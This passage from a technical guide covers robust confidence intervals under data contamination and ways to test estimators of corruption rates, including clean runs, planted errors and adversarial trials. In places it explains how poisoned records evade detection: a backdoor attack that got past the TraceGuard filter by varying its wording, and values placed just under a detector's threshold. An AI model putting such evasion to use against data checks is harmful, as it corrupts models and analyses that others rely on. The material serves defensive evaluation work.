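Under Huber contamination, corruption can add records to the tail of a distribution but cannot remove any. Suppose a user decides in advance to count the values above 2 and finds 22,750 in a million records, as expected for clean data centred on 0. At 97.5% confidence, the underlying share is at most 2.304%. If at least 95% of the data are clean, then at most 2.304/0.95 = 2.43% of clean values exceed 2, so their mean is at most 0.027. The same calculation for the lower tail gives a lower bound of −0.027, so the interval is 0.054 wide. An interval around the median that allowed for 5% corruption would be about 0.14 wide.

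A small share of corrupt records can distort a limit based on a single threshold. If 1% of the records were corrupt and equal to 10, the count above 2 would raise the upper limit from 0.027 to 0.18. Luo and Gao therefore combine the limits from a range of thresholds. Their published interval has the best possible order of width, but its constants are so conservative that it would be about 0.9 wide on a million clean records. The simple median interval is the better choice at that sample size.

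### When more data does not help at all

The disguise relies on the thin tails of the bell curve and on a known spread. Luo and Gao show that under other assumptions, the interval may not shrink however much data the user collects. The table gives shifts in the centre, calculated from their constructions, that 5% corruption can hide.

| Clean data | What corruption can do | Hidden shift |
|---|---|---|
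| Bell curve, known spread | Add records | 0.01 with a million records, falling slowly |
| Bell curve, unknown spread | Add records | 0.04 with any number |
| Laplace distribution | Add records | 0.05 with any number |
| Bell curve, known spread | Add and remove records | 0.125 with any number |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Shifting it by r never raises its height at any point by more than a factor of eʳ, so a slightly shifted copy fits under the original once scaled to 95% of its height. Distributions with still heavier tails behave the same way. Clean data with hard edges are much easier to handle, because a shift would put records beyond the observed edge. For a uniform distribution, the width is of order 1/n + ε.

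An unknown spread is a problem because a slightly narrower bell curve has thinner tails, so it also fits under the original after a small shift. Knowing the spread to within a factor of two doesn't prevent this, nor does a good robust estimate.

The last row is the most relevant to poisoning, because an attacker who replaces records both removes and adds data. Two bell curves whose centres are 0.125 apart differ by 5% in total variation, so changing 5% of the distribution turns one into the other.

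The difficulty also arises with binary data. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that confidence intervals for a proportion are fundamentally harder to construct when the corruption rate is unknown.

### Many dimensions and a computational barrier

Diakonikolas, Gao, Kane and Luo extended these results to records with d measurements in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*. They again assume a maximum rate of 5%, bell-shaped clean data and a known spread. A confidence set is now a region, and the greatest distance between two of its points has an optimal order of

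$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

The method reaches this optimum by applying the one-dimensional limits in every direction and keeping the points that satisfy all of them. Its running time grows exponentially with the dimension d.

They also prove a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, a large class of algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, not individual records. To get a region with a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either a number of queries that is exponential in a power of d, or averages so precise that computing them takes about dᵐ records, up to a constant in the exponent. With d = 100 measurements, going from m = 2 to m = 8 halves the diameter but raises the number of records from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶, if we ignore that constant. By contrast, fast algorithms can estimate the mean itself well without knowing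 the rate.

Computing the minimum contamination fraction cannot certify a good estimate when the clean distribution is taken to be a bell curve centred on that estimate. The estimate is never exactly right, so far enough out in one direction, the assumed curve is vastly higher than the true one. The minimum is therefore 100% even when the data are clean.

Diakonikolas and his co-authors therefore require only some averages to match those of the bell curve. For each candidate rate δ, their algorithm looks for weights of at most 1/(n(1−δ)) that make the weighted means, variances and higher moments match. It then converts the smallest rate for which such weights exist into a radius around the estimate. A lower rate requires more moments to match and gives a smaller radius.

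The algorithm is roughly as efficient as theory allows, but the constants chosen for the proof make it impractical. With those constants, it needs more than 10¹⁷ records to return a finite radius at 95% confidence, and that radius is nearly 8 standard deviations.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Regression can escape the penalty entirely if corruption affects only the noise in the outcome. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume that the inputs are clean and that the noise, corrupt or not, is independent of them. Take a single input x, symmetric around zero, and an outcome y = βx + z, where z is the noise. Dividing by x gives

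$$\frac{y}{x} = \beta + \frac{z}{x}$$

Since x is equally likely to be positive or negative, z/x is symmetric around zero even if z is not. Each ratio y/x is therefore as likely to fall above β as below it. With 100 records, the range from the 40th to the 61st smallest ratio contains β about 96% of the time, whatever the contamination rate.

Corruption still makes the interval wider. Its width is of order

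$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

so it roughly doubles when half of the noise is corrupt. No interval can have a better order of width, even if the user knows the rate.

When there are several inputs, Xie and colleagues first remove the influence of the other inputs from both x and y. They then keep every β whose residuals, after large ones are smoothly capped, are almost uncorrelated with what remains of x. Their proof requires the number of records to be large compared with p²/(1−ε)⁴, where p is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and half of the noise corrupt, that quantity is 1,600. If the inputs are not symmetric, the user can work with differences between pairs of records, which are symmetric.

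These assumptions would hold for warfarin records if typing errors affected doses at random, but not if a contributor raised the recorded doses of heavy patients only, because the errors would then depend on weight, which is an input. They also exclude an attacker who alters the inputs.

Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study an intermediate case. Some of the objects being measured are the wrong ones, such as a few cells of another type in a sequencing experiment. These objects can have any true values, but the instrument measures them with the same Gaussian noise as the clean ones.

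A shifted mean is harder to disguise when the corrupt values also contain noise. Hiding a shift of 0.01 in a million records requires corrupt values with a variance of about 0.96, but if the noise alone has a variance of 1, the measured corrupt values cannot have less. The paper's method uses this restriction to build its interval. For every candidate mean, it subtracts a bell curve centred there, with half the total weight, and checks whether the remainder could be a real distribution blurred by the noise. Subtracting half is safe because the method assumes that most of the data are clean.

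The next table compares the orders of width for a million clean records, again ignoring constants. In every row, the best estimate has an error of order 0.001.

| What the user assumes | Width for clean data | With a million records |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary corruption, known spread | 1/√log n | 0.27 |
| Arbitrary corruption, unknown spread | Does not shrink | – |
| Wrong objects, same noise, known spread | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
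| Wrong objects, same noise, unknown spread, maximum rate of one third | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 |
| Regression with corruption only in the noise | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |

The user has to choose an assumption about the corruption beforehand, from knowledge of how the data came about. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid under arbitrary corruption cannot reach the shorter width when only the objects are wrong, so a user cannot start with the most cautious assumption and let the data narrow the interval.

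## Testing an estimator before relying on it

An estimator can return a plausible rate for data that contain no corruption, and some estimators return very different rates for the same data. Both faults take little effort to find, so a user should check for them before planting corruption or asking someone to try to make the method fail.

### Clean data first

The first check is to run the estimator on clean data and record its estimate. Data from a verified source will do if it resembles the rest of the data. Otherwise, the user can fit a model to the suspect data, use the model to simulate many clean datasets of the same size, and run the estimator on each.

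Suppose the estimate for 1,000 suspect records is 3%, while 99 simulated clean datasets give estimates from 0.4% to 1.7%, with an average of 1%. If the suspect data were clean and followed the model used in the simulations, their estimate would exceed all 99 simulated estimates only about one time in a hundred. If the clean estimates had ranged up to 3.5%, an estimate of 3% would be no evidence of corruption.

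The clean range can vary a lot between datasets. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured it for a method called the label-swap audit. The audit works out which parts of a trained classifier's network each training example would change. It compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class, first under the recorded label and then under the closest other class. The audit flags the label if the other class fits better, and the share of labels flagged is the estimated rate. The table shows estimates for two collections of small photographs with clean labels.

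| Clean dataset | Audit after 2 passes through the data | Audit after 40 passes | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The 9% arises because the model had seen the data only twice and had not yet learned all 100 classes. It misclassified 8.8% of the images, and the audit flagged most of those. A user who had tested the audit only on CIFAR-10 would take 9% as a sign of serious corruption. The clean run should therefore match the real one in sample size, number of classes and length of training. It should also match the mix of sources, since Li and colleagues' TraceGuard filter removed 5–10% of clean data from single sources but 20% of a clean mixture.

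Another weakness of simulated data is that they follow the model. If the real clean residuals have heavier tails than the simulated ones, the clean range will be too low. The user should therefore also simulate clean data that break the model in plausible ways. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) does this for a related problem, estimating how common each class is in a new dataset. The method assumes that members of a class look the same in the old and new data. When this held, prediction sets built from the estimates contained the right answer 90% of the time, as intended. Raising the variance within each class by 20% pushed coverage below 90% at every sample size, even with the correct class weights.

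A clean run can also show that a method does not work at all. Ozbek and colleagues dropped a twelfth anomaly detector from their water-treatment study because, with clean data, it appeared to rank attacks as more normal than normal operation.

### Same data, different runs

The next step is to repeat the estimate with new random starts, different splits of the data and slightly different settings. The label-swap audit gave these estimates when the experimenters trained each model five times on the same data:

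| Model and data | True rate | Estimates in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, photographs with human labels | 39.4% | 29.3%, 28.7%, 29.0%, 29.3%, 28.5% |
| RoBERTa, pairs of questions | 38.8% | 2.3%, 46.7%, 39.2%, 3.6%, 33.8% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 37.4% | 0.9%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0% |

The audit clearly fails in the second row. A user who ran it once could have got 2.3% or 46.7%, and the average of the five runs, 25%, is not close to any of them. The failure in the third row is more dangerous because the runs agree almost perfectly on an estimate about 40 times too low. Repeating the audit can therefore give a user reason to reject an estimate, but agreement between runs is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

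Some methods repeat the fit internally, which hides disagreement between fits. γGMM, the mixture method of Perini and colleagues, pools the results of ten fits. It also restarts, up to 100 times, if a fit gives too high a probability that the most anomalous group exceeds 15% of the data, judged against the user's own answer about heavy contamination. The final result may therefore exclude fits that contradict the user's expectations. Looking at the fits separately and counting the discarded ones can reveal this disagreement.

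An estimator's settings need testing too. With a rule that resets its cutoff after every fit, a small change in the cutoff can make the loop settle on a very different result, so the user should try several nearby values. For methods that use a trained model, the length of training is also a setting. On food photographs with labels from the web, where 19.2% of the labels were wrong, the audit's estimate was 36.1% after two training passes, 16.2% after ten and 13.1% after forty. It must have crossed the true rate between the second and tenth passes, but the estimates alone don't show when.

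The percentage of training labels that the model reproduces is a rough guide to whether the audit's estimate is too high or too low. After two passes, the model reproduced about 65% of them, so the audit flagged many correct labels that the model had not yet learned. Once a model reproduces nearly all its labels, the audit is more likely to miss wrong ones.

Estimates that use held-out data can also change for reasons other than wrong labels. One simple estimate of the corruption rate is the share of held-out images on which a model disagrees with the recorded label. When the experimenters added visual noise to held-out CIFAR-10 images, this estimate exceeded the true rate in the training set by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training labels had not changed. Using only 300 randomly chosen held-out images changed the estimates by at most 2.6 points on average.

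Comparing several models is useful only if they are different enough to disagree. Horváth and colleagues count a label as wrong if three briefly trained models all give it a probability below one half. When 25% of the labels were wrong, this method estimated 23%, partly because two errors cancelled out. It missed 20% of the wrong labels, and 12% of the labels it counted as wrong were correct. They also plot how much each example's rank by loss varies between the models. If hardly any example's rank varies, the models are too similar or have memorised the labels, and their agreement means little.

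### Planting known corruption

Running the estimator on clean data shows its false alarms but not how much corruption it misses. To measure what it misses, the user can add corrupted records and see how far the estimate rises. Software testers have long used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) applies it to leaked test questions, inserting known ones into the training data to calibrate a predictor of what a model has memorised.

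Suppose a dataset has N records, of which a share ε is corrupt, and the user adds δN corrupted records. There are then (ε+δ)N corrupt records out of (1+δ)N, so the true rate rises to

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{1+\delta}$$

If the estimator detects a share r of the corruption and raises no false alarms, its estimates before and after planting are

$$a = r\varepsilon, \qquad b = \frac{r(\varepsilon+\delta)}{1+\delta}$$

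Multiplying b by 1+δ and subtracting a leaves rδ, which gives

$$r = \frac{(1+\delta)\,b - a}{\delta}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{a}{r}$$

Suppose the estimate for 1,000 records is 3%, and it rises to 6.5% after the user plants 50 corrupted records. The estimator detected 30 records before planting and about 68 out of 1,050 after, so it detected about 38 of the 50 planted records. This puts r at about 0.77 and the true rate at about 3.9%.

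False alarms do not affect the calculation of r if planting leaves their number unchanged, but the second step then needs the earlier formula for a fallible inspector. If the estimator flags a share f of clean records, the true rate is (a − f)/(r − f), a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. Using the clean-run average of 1% as f lowers the estimate from 3.9% to 2.6%.

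The result is less precise than it looks. If the user can count how many of the 50 planted records the estimator flags, the 95% margin of error on r is about 12 percentage points either way. That uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for cases where both error rates are estimates.

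If r is very low, the correction is hardly worth making. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with AI agents. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%, and even that range is rough. If it reports none, no correction is possible.

Planting several amounts, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, shows whether r stays constant. If r falls as the amount grows, the estimator has a ceiling. Hölder-DPO's estimate, for example, levelled off above a true rate of 20%. The planted records may also hide the real ones by inflating the noise estimate, so the user should check that the estimator still flags the records it flagged before. If a method works on a trained model, each test requires retraining the model.

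Flipping existing labels differs slightly from adding records because the dataset does not grow and, if there are only two classes, flipping a wrong label corrects it. With 39 wrong labels in 1,000, flipping 50 at random would correct about two of them.

### Real errors that are harder to find

The calculation is valid only if the planted corruption is as easy to detect as the real corruption. After 40 passes, the label-swap audit gave the same estimate, 19.2%, for a version of CIFAR-100 with 19.7% random errors and for one in which human annotators had mislabelled 41.3% of the images. It had caught about 95% of the random errors but only 45% of the human ones. A user who corrected the second estimate by planting random errors would therefore have raised it only to about 20%, less than half the true rate.

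Human annotators tend to confuse similar things, such as two kinds of tree, and those mistakes are harder to detect than random ones. In a test with 1,000 species, the audit found 97% of the labels the experimenters had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one.

In *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of error in data on which crop grows where. They changed some labels to a random crop, changed others to a crop that grows in the same area, and in a third test corrupted every record from one source. Their detector flags records that differ from nearby records of the same crop. In South-Eastern Asia, random errors were 5 times as common among flagged records as in the data overall, and errors between local crops were 3 times as common. An estimate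 calibrated on random errors would therefore put the rate of errors between local crops about 40% too low, ignoring false alarms.

The detector did no better than chance when a whole source was corrupt, because the corrupt records were then consistent with one another. Planting scattered errors would not reveal this weakness. Someone testing an estimator on data pooled from many contributors should corrupt all of one contributor's records, as well as scattering errors across all contributors.

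One limit survives even if the real errors are hard to find. Since r cannot exceed 1, the true rate must be at least

$$\frac{a-f}{1-f}$$

In the example, the highest clean-run estimate is 1.7%, and using it as f gives a lower limit of 1.3%. This limit depends on the clean runs being realistic, but not on any assumption about how visible the corruption is.

### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker will try to make poisoned records less visible than the planted ones. Suppose an estimator counts values more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the user plants values at 5 standard deviations, the estimator finds them all, so r is 1. An attacker who puts 5% of the data at 2.9 standard deviations shifts the mean by 0.145 standard deviations without raising the estimate.

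The last check is to give a colleague the full method and its settings, and ask them to plant a known number of records that do as much harm as possible while barely raising the estimate. The user then compares the estimate and the harm with those from an undisguised attack. The result is bad if the disguised attack still works but the estimate has barely risen. If the disguise also ruins the attack, it poses little threat.

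A method that passes the test against one attack may still fail against another. Text-Guided Backdoor largely evaded the TraceGuard filter by varying its wording, but Li and colleagues found that the filter still caught every poisoned pair when two other attacks varied theirs.

The colleague should also tailor the attack to the method. Ozbek and colleagues compared 33 clean runs with 396 contaminated ones, using three kinds of contamination and three random seeds. One kind used the attack records closest to the average normal record, which were expected to be the hardest to notice. In small amounts, these often did less harm than attack records chosen at random. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the clean data cut the best detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.88 to 0.44.

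Four other detectors never lost more than 0.07, but none of the attacks was optimised against a particular detector, so a determined attacker might do better. Keeping some details secret, such as random seeds, may help. The theory behind the ranking method of Horváth and colleagues, for instance, assumes that the attacker fixes the corrupt labels before the user trains the comparison models.

### What to report

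Reports of these tests often give precision, the share of flagged records that are corrupt, but precision depends on how common corruption is. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran one detector of market-moving announcements on three sets of dates. False detections made up 0% of the results when every date had a real announcement, 9% when 82% did, and 81.7% when about 10% did. Planting corruption makes it more common and so raises precision, from about 68% to 86% in the example with 1% false alarms. The share of corrupt records flagged and the share of clean records flagged are better to report, because they depend less on the true rate of corruption.

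A report of an estimated rate should state:

- what counts as corrupt, and whether the rate is a share of the whole dataset or a ratio to the clean part;
- what the method assumes about the clean data and the corruption, and which assumptions the user tested (the independence assumption of Hirose and colleagues, for example, comes with its own test);
- how the user obtained clean data, and the range of estimates on them;
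- every setting, start and split that the user tried, with all the resulting estimates, and for a trained model the share of its training labels that it reproduces;
- what kind of corruption the user planted, how much, and what share the estimator detected;
- whether anyone tried to evade the method, and how;
- whether the figure is a lower limit, a best estimate or an upper limit.

For the invented dataset, the main result might read: "The estimator flagged 3.0% of the 1,000 records, compared with 0.4% to 1.7% in 99 simulated clean datasets. Across ten random starts, the flagged share ranged from 2.8% to 3.2%. The estimator detected about 77% of 50 planted random errors. If the real errors are as easy to detect as the planted ones, about 2.6% of the records are corrupt. If they are harder to detect, the rate is higher, and we can give only a lower limit of 1.3%. We did not test corruption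 designed to evade detection."
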